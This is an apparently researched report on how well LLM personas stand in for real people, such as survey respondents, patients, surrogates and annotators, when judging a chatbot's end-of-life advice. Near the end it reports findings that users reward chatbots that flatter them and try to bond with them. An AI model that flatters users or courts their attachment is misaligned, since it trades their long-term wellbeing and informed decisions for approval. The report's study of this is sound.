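Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, compared with up to 67% in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues call this stereotyping, but flattening, a loss of variation within groups, can by itself produce a high η² (the share of variation explained). Suppose two equal-sized groups average 2.8 and 3.2 on a question, so the variance between them is 0.04. If the variance within each group is 1.96, η² is 2%. If the variance within each group shrinks to 0.04 and the averages stay the same, η² rises to 50%.

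Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the gaps, by comparing the groups with the highest and lowest share of people at the top of the scale. In Sonnet 4.6's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. These multiples are probably too high, because the researchers simulated only about 100 people per question, or about 14 in each of seven political categories. Even if the true share were 20% in every category, samples of 14 would typically produce a gap of nearly 30 points by chance. But chance cannot explain the largest simulated gaps. When asked whether the government or individuals should take responsibility for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated ones differed by 74.

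*Plausible but Not Valid* did not find the same exaggeration. The study changed one fact in a worker's profile, kept the rest fixed and had 37 models retake a Lithuanian workplace survey. Switching the worker between ordinary employee and manager moved answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the 0.46 difference between real employees and managers. Changing education moved answers by 0.33, compared with 0.44 in the human data. Changing gender moved them by 0.06, and the men and women in the survey did not differ significantly.

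The topics may explain the disagreement, since models may have absorbed stronger stereotypes about politics than about managers. The Lithuanian profiles also contained 11 facts, so no single fact had to determine the answer. Neither study measured the gap between religious and secular personas, so a developer testing end-of-life advice would have to check that gap against real patients.

### One answer and the next

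Researchers often want to know how answers to different questions are related, for instance whether patients who distrust hospitals also object to stopping dialysis. The Lithuanian survey allows a detailed test, because 263 employees answered 68 questions about their attitudes to change at work, their engagement and their performance. In the human data, employees who were one standard deviation more positive about change were on average 0.42 standard deviations more engaged. With attitudes held constant, employees who were one standard deviation more engaged rated their own performance 0.39 standard deviations higher on average. The indirect link from attitudes to performance through engagement is therefore 0.42 × 0.39, or about 0.16.

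Most models got the direction of such links right but often not their strength. Five of the 37 models put the indirect link at 0.69 to 1.19, four to seven times too high. Of seven indirect links that were not significant in people, four were significant in the simulated answers.

The most common fault in the models' answers was too much consistency between scales. A standard check flags two scales when their answers correlate so strongly that they may measure the same thing. It flagged 33% of the pairs of scales in the human data and 67% in the average model's data. A model told to play a conscientious employee may answer as if that employee were good at everything, much as every persona in the table of ten patients rated respect and clarity alike.

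*Plausible but Not Valid* combines five such comparisons into an overall score from 0 to 1. The best language model scored 0.81, roughly the same as a statistical model and a little below the 0.89 scored by the real answers of the 100 people simulated. The language model needed no real questionnaires, while the statistical model needed 163.

The simulated answers did worse on other checks. A simple classifier could tell any model's questionnaires from real ones almost perfectly. When applied to real people, a prediction formula trained on simulated answers did worse than predicting the average for everyone, while a formula trained on real answers explained 28% of the variation.

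Averaging several models made the relations between answers less accurate, though it can improve an estimate of a group's average. The average across all models scored 0.56, lower than any single model, because averaging removed the differences between simulated people. The survey covers workers in one country during the first COVID-19 lockdown, so the exact figures may not carry over to patients' values. Even so, a developer who wants to know why patients object to an answer should not infer the reasons from correlations among personas.

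### Digital twins and the questions nobody asked

A digital twin is a persona built from one person's own data. Peng's team built twins using more than 500 answers per person from Twin-2K-500, a survey of 2,058 Americans, and tested them on new studies of the same people. The twins matched individuals only weakly. Ahn and colleagues set out to explain why this much information helps so little.

They compared the twins with a baseline that predicts the average of other people's answers to the question. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The measure differs slightly between datasets, so scores can be compared only within a row.

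| Dataset | LLM personas | Other people's average |
|---|---|---|
| New studies of the Twin-2K-500 participants | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 survey | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| American political survey (Argyle's GPT-3 answers) | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The average scored highest every time. Like Chen's lookup table, it requires real answers to the same question, but its success shows that a high accuracy score is weak evidence that a persona reflects the particular person it represents.

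Ahn and colleagues then split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's particular view of this question + noise

Suppose the average patient rates an answer 3 for respect. The widow's general tendency is to rate everything half a point higher than others do. Her particular view of this answer is lower than her other ratings would suggest, because it calls dialysis "futile". Noise is the part of her rating that would change if she rated the same answer again next month.

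The researchers could measure these parts because participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Leaving aside the average, general tendencies accounted for 6.4% of the variation, particular views for 54.8% and noise for 38.8%. So most of the variation between people is stable, and most of that stable variation is specific to the question. The twins recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their particular views, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of those views.

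A longer description doesn't solve this, because it describes what a person is like in general. In the new studies, personas with no description explained 0.1% of how people's answers differed from the average. Adding demographics raised this to 2.2%, and using the full record raised it to 4.4%. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve on 4.4%. The personas did contain some information about the individuals they were based on, since pairing each person with someone else's persona reduced the figure to almost nothing.

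The twins captured people's particular views much better on some topics than on others, explaining 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about support for policies but 0.4% on 29 other questions. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them. In the new studies, a regression trained on other participants' answers explained about twice as much of the variation (9%) from the same records, which suggests that the model left some information unused. For end-of-life care, a record of what a patient has said about earlier treatment decisions would probably help more than another hundred questions about her personality.

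Ahn and colleagues did not test the interview-based personas that Park's team built, which did capture something about individuals. A developer also doesn't always need each persona to match a particular person. To estimate patients' approval rate, the personas only need to get the average right. But if the developer plans to correct the personas with a human sample, the gain depends on how well each persona matches the person it represents.

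### Describing a group from outside

Another problem shows up when personas answer in their own words, but not in survey answers. For *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, their values and an average day. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions in the role of each person, with four levels of demographic detail, which made 1,512 personas.

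The personas wrote about race, while the people, whatever their race, wrote mostly about work, family, time and things they liked. "Heritage" and "community" were among the most distinctive words of Native American personas, "resilience" of Black ones, and "abuela", Spanish for grandmother, of Hispanic ones. This continued even when the model was also given the person's job, age and relationship status. The personas' tone was also flattering. A program that scores positive sentiment gave Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and Hispanic people 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the pattern "algorithmic othering", in which minorities become highly visible but less authentic.

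The comparison is not quite even, because the models' prompts specified a race while the participants were not reminded of theirs. A person told to write as "a 32-year-old Black woman" might also mention race. But developers write personas this way, so the bias would affect their tests too. The models are old, and newer ones may show the bias more subtly.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues explain the pattern through markedness, an idea from linguistics. Speakers treat the majority as the default, which needs no comment, and describe everyone else by how they differ. A model trained on such language builds characters around those differences.

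The source of the training text may add to this. People rarely state their race or religion when they write about their day, so a text that contains the words "devout widow" is often someone else's description of one. A model told to be a devout widow may then repeat what outsiders say about such women. This would be misportrayal, which differs from flattening because the simulated widows could vary a great deal and still all reflect an outsider's idea of a widow. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that models cannot reliably portray identity groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* summarises them as arguing that prompts that name a single attribute produce only a few generic characters.

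In the end-of-life test, an inaccurate widow persona might mention God in every message. A chatbot could easily respect a faith that the user keeps mentioning, so the test would not show how it treats a patient who mentions her church once.

### The same moral judgement, a different decision

A model can also agree with people on one moral question and disagree on the next. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* tested this with questions about allocating donated kidneys. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked, took drugs or ate badly, which may have contributed to the kidney failure. The researchers gave 12 models the questions from an earlier study of people, and ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

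People rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at an average of 4.42 out of 5, and the models averaged 4.43. The next decision was who should get the kidney.

| | Gave the kidney to Patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |
| Models without it | 24.7% |

Most models chose to select a patient at random in nearly every run. They also rated deciding by behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). They still preferred the random option when the researchers reworded it, for example as flipping a coin. In their written reasoning, the models usually acknowledged that Patient B was responsible, then set this aside for the sake of equal treatment.

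An evaluation with stakeholders is supposed to find out what they think, and here the models' answers would have shown a consensus for a lottery that most participants rejected. A developer who had checked the models only on responsibility would have seen an almost perfect match and missed this disagreement. The models may still have the better moral argument. Ethicists disagree about whether behaviour should count, and the participants were mostly Western and educated.

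With more reasoning, most of the models gave higher ratings of responsibility, but their choices moved, if anything, further from people's. The models played ordinary study participants with no personal description, so a persona who believes that people should live with the consequences of their actions might choose differently. To represent patients with such personas, the developer would first have to know how many patients hold that belief.

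### Personas built from measured values

The best evidence for improvement comes from personas that start with what people value. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used ten World Values Survey items that place people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. They had a model turn each person's answers into sentences beginning with "You" and instructed it to block unwarranted inferences. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not suggest conservative views on everything. Sentences written without this precaution produced larger errors.

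Abels and colleagues then simulated 10 countries with 12 models. The table gives the average distance between simulated and real national averages, as a percentage of the answer scale.

| Instruction to the model | Ten countries | UK | Ghana | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a typical human | 16.4 | 12.4 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Answer as someone from the country | 15.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
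| Demographic personas | 13.8 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Value personas | 10.8 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 12.5 |

Value personas did best on average in every country and helped most where models had been worst. The error is still about one point on a ten-point scale.

The answers were also too uniform, so Abels and colleagues adjusted their spread. The usual method is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely, but this also moves the average towards the middle of the scale. They added a second term to cancel the movement:

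new probability of answer r ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(βr)

A temperature T above 1 widens the spread, and β restores the original average. Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 60% and 20%, for an average of 3.94. Setting T to 2 alone would lower the average to 3.66. With the right β, the average stays at 3.94 and the standard deviation rises from 0.77 to 0.99. The researchers chose T using human answers to other questions. The resulting spread was much closer to the real one, although the adjustment does not make any individual persona more like the person it represents.

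These gains hold on new questions, since Abels and colleagues tested 35 that they had not used to build the personas. But some of the 35 are closely related to questions they did use. For example, a person's view of homosexuality, included in a persona, helps predict whether that person thinks divorce is justifiable. The gains have not been shown for new groups, because the researchers built each country's personas from the values of people in that country. They also compared their personas only with other ways of prompting, so a regression on the same ten answers might do as well.

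In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions further from the original ones. They took survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries and had models turn them into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that did not. This gave about 500,000 examples. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries to favour the fitting replies. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of managers' cultural values with its own questions and participants. Compared with the model before this training, the distance from the country's GLOBE profile fell by 16% for Japan and 28% for India.

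Indian and Japanese evaluators picked the trained model's reply as more typical of their country about 71% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. The researchers chose the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker in ordinary use.

But the five trained copies were still very similar, with only about 18% of the variation found between the real country profiles. Part of the gain may therefore come from a shift that suits all five countries, rather than from learning what distinguishes India or Japan. Scoring the Indian copy against Japan's profile would help settle this. Agarwal and colleagues also tested each copy on the country that supplied its training data, so the results do not show what would happen with a country, or a religious minority, that the survey missed.

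Most of the gain from fine-tuning has disappeared where researchers have tested the models on new studies with new participants. Ahn and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. The better model explained 3.7% of how individuals differed from the average in those experiments, but only 1.8% in 40 experiments it had not seen, the same as GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training. Fine-tuning can also improve one kind of match while damaging another. When Peng's team trained GPT-4.1 on the twins' earlier answers, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it captured individuals' particular views less than half as well, and its averages moved further from the real ones.

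A developer can use the World Values Survey to build value personas for Ghana or Japan, but no such survey exists for elderly religious patients on dialysis. To build personas for them the same way, the developer would have to find some of these patients and ask about their values, and could ask them to rate the chatbot's advice at the same time.

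## Whether a role-player can judge on another person's behalf

An actor can play a frightened patient exactly as scripted and still not know whether that patient would have felt respected. The script covers what she fears and when to mention it, but seldom how she would feel about a doctor who answers kindly while repeatedly looking at the clock. The actor has to guess or report their own feelings.

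Actors who play patients for medical students fill in forms that mix two tasks. Tamblyn points out that an actor who records whether a student asked about allergies is standing in for a medical teacher, who could have watched and ticked the same box. An actor who rates how well the student communicated is standing in for the patient. When Tamblyn wrote in 1989, nobody had reported comparing actors' ratings of communication with real patients' ratings.

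### Remembering what the student did

The last study in Tamblyn's thesis dealt mostly with the easier task, since most of its 252 items were about whether a student had taken some action. Forty-four actors from Manitoba and Southern Illinois watched videotapes of 456 examination encounters, each rating only the case they had played a few months earlier. Two ratings of the same encounter agreed on an average of 81% of items, which includes some agreement by chance.

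Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two actors record whether students washed their hands, and each ticks "yes" for 80% of the students. If they ticked at random at that rate, both would tick "yes" for 64% of students and both would tick "no" for 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The average kappa in Tamblyn's study was 0.45.

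The correlation between two actors' total scores for the same encounters was about 0.41, roughly half of what researchers usually require. Judging the same tapes, actors from Southern Illinois would have failed 50% of the students and actors from Manitoba 33%. In one case, with 35 students, the Southern Illinois actor would have failed 32, while the two Manitoba actors would have failed 6 and 10. A developer who relied on one actor, or one persona model, to decide whether a chatbot was acceptable would run the same risk that the verdict depended on which one they chose.

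Actors who portrayed their case more accurately also rated more consistently. The correlation between an actor's script accuracy and the consistency of their scores for the same encounters on two occasions was 0.66, perhaps because a careful actor with a good memory does well at both. But consistent scores can still be wrong, for example when an actor always marks too kindly.

Later work on 53 visits to doctors, who did not know which patient was the actor, found a clearer difference between how well actors played a patient and how well they recorded what the doctor did. The actors presented 96.45% of the case correctly, and their records agreed with videotapes of the visits with a kappa of 0.71. These figures are on different scales, but only the recording errors affected the results. Doctors tended to score higher for quality of care when the actor's record was less accurate, with a correlation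 of 0.38 for the overall score and 0.55 for questions about medical history. A likely reason, which Tamblyn had already suggested, is that actors who cannot remember whether something happened tend to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt.

An LLM persona can reread the whole conversation before rating it, so it should make fewer errors of this kind. That advantage does not extend to judging how the widow would have felt.

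### Reporting how the patient felt

Actors and real patients appear to value different things in a medical student. Researchers gave both groups a similar questionnaire. In both groups, trust in the student correlated closely with willingness to recommend the student (0.89 among patients and 0.86 among actors). The other strongest links among patients were with discussing treatment and reviewing the next steps, but among actors they were with seeming competent and making a personal connection.

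We would expect this if the actors were reporting their own experience. Unlike a patient, an actor doesn't have to go home and follow the treatment, so has no next steps to worry about. A persona has none either, and might praise a warm answer about stopping dialysis that never mentions who would look after the widow in her last days. However, the comparison shows only what went with a good rating in each group, not how often a patient and an actor would disagree about the same student.

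A rater's own background may also affect their ratings. Rezaei and Mehrabani (2014), in *A comparison of the scorings of real and standardized patients*, collected scores from 93 real patients and 90 actors on the communication skills of 80 physicians. Scores rose with the rater's age, and men and more educated people reported poor communication more often. If age itself affects how people rate doctors, a young actor playing an 82-year-old may still rate as a young person would, even if the script specifies the character's age.

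Several studies have compared actors' judgments with those of professional observers rather than patients. In *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation*, actors played a woman who had seen blood in the toilet and feared cancer. They then said whether they were satisfied with the young doctor, and observers judged the doctor's communication from a videotape. The two assessments differed in 26% of the 62 consultations. The actors may still have responded as a real patient would, because a frightened patient may feel reassured by a doctor whose technique is poor, or remain frightened after a doctor has done everything correctly. Without real patients' judgments, it is impossible to tell whether the actors or the observers came closer to a patient's view.

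*Perspective matters* gives a reason to prefer the actor. It compared actors' ratings from inside the role with ratings from outside it, and concluded that the inside ratings reflected the patient's emotions and seemed more authentic. The external ratings were based more on professional aspects of communication. This supports having a persona talk to the chatbot before judging it, provided that a model playing the widow has something that works like her emotional reaction.

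People can also judge without acting. An analogue patient watches a recorded consultation and rates it as if they were the patient. For the end-of-life test, a developer could ask elderly churchgoers who are not on dialysis to read the conversations and rate the advice. They would share the widow's age and faith, though not her illness or her decision, and would be much easier to recruit. But people may rate a recording differently from a live encounter. In Tamblyn's study, actors scored encounters with Manitoba students at 72% on average during the examination and 64.8% from videotape. Since most of the items they rated concerned what the student did, not how the patient felt, the gap is probably due more to memory than to emotion.

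### Relatives who choose for a patient

Medicine has a closer parallel to judging by someone else's values. When patients cannot decide about their own treatment, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. Most US states tell surrogates to make the choice the patient would have made, which is also what a developer asks of a persona. Researchers test surrogates by describing hypothetical illnesses to patients, asking which treatments they would want, and having the surrogates predict the answers.

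*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies. The review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers, mostly about treatment to keep the patient alive. Surrogates answered correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those the law appointed by default, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

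On a yes-or-no question, tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time, so 68% is a modest improvement. But when most patients want the same thing, a surrogate can score well by naming the popular choice, so the coin is too weak a comparison. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* shows how much this matters. Its 200 patient-surrogate pairs answered questions about treatment and research after a stroke, and surrogates matched patients 76.5% of the time overall. The table uses the paper's published counts and totals to compare the two sets of answers.

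| Would the patient want | Patients saying yes | Surrogates predicting yes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug, rather than no treatment | 97.5% | 97.5% | 96% | 0.18 |
| A procedure to remove the clot, rather than the drug | 9.5% | 5.5% | 87% | 0.07 |
| To join a standard randomised trial, rather than take the drug | 21.5% | 13.5% | 74% | 0.11 |
| To join an adaptive trial, rather than take the drug | 58% | 50% | 49% | −0.02 |

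Surrogates agreed with patients 96% of the time on the drug because almost everyone wanted it. Five patients did not, and surrogates identified only one of them. On the adaptive trial, where patients were divided, surrogates did no better than chance. Yet as a group, surrogates came within eight points of the patients' answers on every question.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* states that surrogates in general are no more reliable than chance. The stroke results come close to supporting this claim, but four hypothetical questions cannot establish it for all treatment decisions. In the studies of dementia and other cognitive impairment that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviewed, agreement varied widely, from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

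The evidence is mixed on whether talking about the patient's wishes makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it did not, and *I Wish I Knew* finds that it mainly makes surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". But the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In the same study, not going to church was associated with a 34% increase. One small study cannot show that churchgoers' wishes are harder to predict, but it is a reason for caution when predicting the widow's.

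Surrogates make many mistakes even though they know far more about the patient than a persona's description contains. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that they believed in following their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Differences in how much risk each partner would accept may also explain some errors. A language model's trained preferences can similarly interfere with its judgment, even though it has no wishes about its own death, as they did when models chose a lottery for the donated kidney. Patients also change their minds, and according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% do so unpredictably.

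### Predicting the choice from statistics

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative could. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. They based the rule on surveys of the US public and applied it to scenarios from the earlier studies. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios that suited the rule were easier.

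The rule was as accurate as the surrogates without any information about the individual, so the surrogates seem to have gained little from what they knew. But two methods with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that refuses treatment for everyone in that position would be wrong about all of the remaining 25%. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that some religious and cultural groups have systematically different end-of-life preferences, which their data did not let them include. If the widow belongs to such a group, the rule may be wrong about her and most people like her, whereas her daughter could still be right.

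Newer predictors do use personal information. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) trained models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used data likely to appear in health records, and a third added information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. That figure is more impressive if the participants were evenly split between wanting and not wanting resuscitation.

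In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose going further by using a language model to predict a patient's preferences from material about that individual. They argue that this is technically feasible and ethically desirable, but they did not test it. Such a predictor would effectively be a persona, and the Swiss results suggest that it should be more accurate than both the patient's partner and a model given only a few demographic facts.

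### Personas as patients reading a hospital summary

In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested personas on judging whether patients can understand the written summary they take home from intensive care. They recruited 96 people online to read a summary and answer ten questions. Eight were about information in the summary, such as the diagnosis, and two were about how clear or difficult it was. GPT-4 answered the same questions while role-playing a person with a given education, gender or history of medical visits.

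| Persona described by | Same answer on information | Same answer on clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower education | 72% | 75% |
| Higher education | 88% | 75% |
| Male | 97% | 25% |
| Female | 44% | 38% |
| Random guessing | 28% | 27% |

The male personas illustrate why the two tasks need separate tests. They matched men almost perfectly on what the summary said, but did no better than guessing on whether it was clear. *Simulating the Patient's Perspective*, a later account by the same team, reports the 88%, 97% and 44% figures and calls the personas' performance by gender highly erratic.

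Part of that may be noise, because each figure in the right-hand column rests on only eight comparisons (two clarity questions for each of four summaries), so 25% means two matches and 75% means six. GPT-4 is also old, and the participants were online workers, none of them over 64, reading about someone else's illness. The study therefore supports testing judgements separately more strongly than it supports the claim that men's opinions are especially hard to predict.

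### Personas as annotators

More evidence comes from annotation, in which people label texts as, say, offensive or polite. Annotators often disagree, and researchers have tried to use personas to reproduce these disagreements. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had the small model Llama2-13B play eight annotators who label abusive conversations. Seven of the eight human annotators resembled, to varying degrees, the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia. The eighth resembled another persona, also a white woman from the UK, and the remaining six personas resembled none of the annotators.

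Sarumi and colleagues could not pair each persona with the person it described, so a poor match does not prove that the model misread a particular individual. In their other dataset, six annotators, three of them Muslims or immigrants, had labelled tweets about Brexit as hateful or not. The persona of a Muslim man who had migrated to the UK most resembled two of the other three annotators, who had a Western background. The personas also agreed with one another about the tweets far more than the people did, scoring 0.58 to 0.81 on a measure similar to kappa, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, compared with 0.35 for the people.

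A larger test used 23 newer models. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared the models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of 971 annotators, whom they grouped by gender, age, race and education. Their measure takes account of how far apart two sets of ratings are on the five-point scale:

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps that ratings must move to make the two sets match) / 4

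One text was a Reddit comment hoping that courts would strike down certain laws and that men would stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When Llama 70B played a woman rating the comment, it put 84% of the probability on "not offensive at all", as though women would agree with the comment. Its similarity to the women's ratings was 0.67, hardly better than the 0.64 it scored with no description of the rater. Describing the rater as a man raised its similarity to four men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91.

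Four people are too few to represent women or men, but the full results show a related problem. Without any description, the models' ratings were closest to those of white, college-educated annotators. Adding a description tended to move the ratings of instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and describing two attributes made it worse. Averaged over all groups, descriptions made little difference.

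Occhipinti and colleagues did not test religion, and their oldest annotators were in their sixties, so their result doesn't establish that describing the widow would make a model judge less like her. But given that result, the developer can't assume that a description can only help. The developer should compare the ratings of the persona, and of the same model given no description, with those of real patients.

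On other tasks a persona changes little. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) asked models to judge whether search results were relevant to a query. For most models, the judgements stayed close to those made without a persona, and any movement towards human judgements was inconsistent. The small effect may be harmless here, since people of different backgrounds probably agree more about relevance than about respect.

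### Rating a chatbot as a particular person would

Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of the people it was playing, a comparison missing from the PERSONA testbed. The simulated users, like the stroke surrogates, predicted the group's preference much better than an individual's.

Some of the conversations resembled the widow's. Participants talked to the chatbots about something that reflected their values, such as religion or family, about a subject that divided their community, and about their emotional wellbeing. They did not know which chatbot was which. The simulated users chose different topics from the people they represented and were far more like one another than those people were. The position of an answer on the screen also influenced their choices more than it influenced people's. A developer can easily detect this bias by swapping the order of two answers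 and checking whether the persona's choice changes.

Matching people's ratings is also an imperfect goal. Kirk and colleagues found that participants rewarded chatbots that flattered them and tried to form a relationship with them. They warn that both behaviors may do harm in the long run. A persona that judged exactly as the widow would might therefore prefer a chatbot that agreed with everything she said about dialysis, even if she later wished it had told her more.

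Their participants were online volunteers choosing between chatbots, not patients deciding about their own treatment, and GPT-4o is well behind today's models. Nobody appears to have published the test that the developer needs. In that test, dialysis patients would rate advice about stopping treatment, personas of those same patients would rate the same advice, and the patients would rate it again later to show how consistent their own ratings are.
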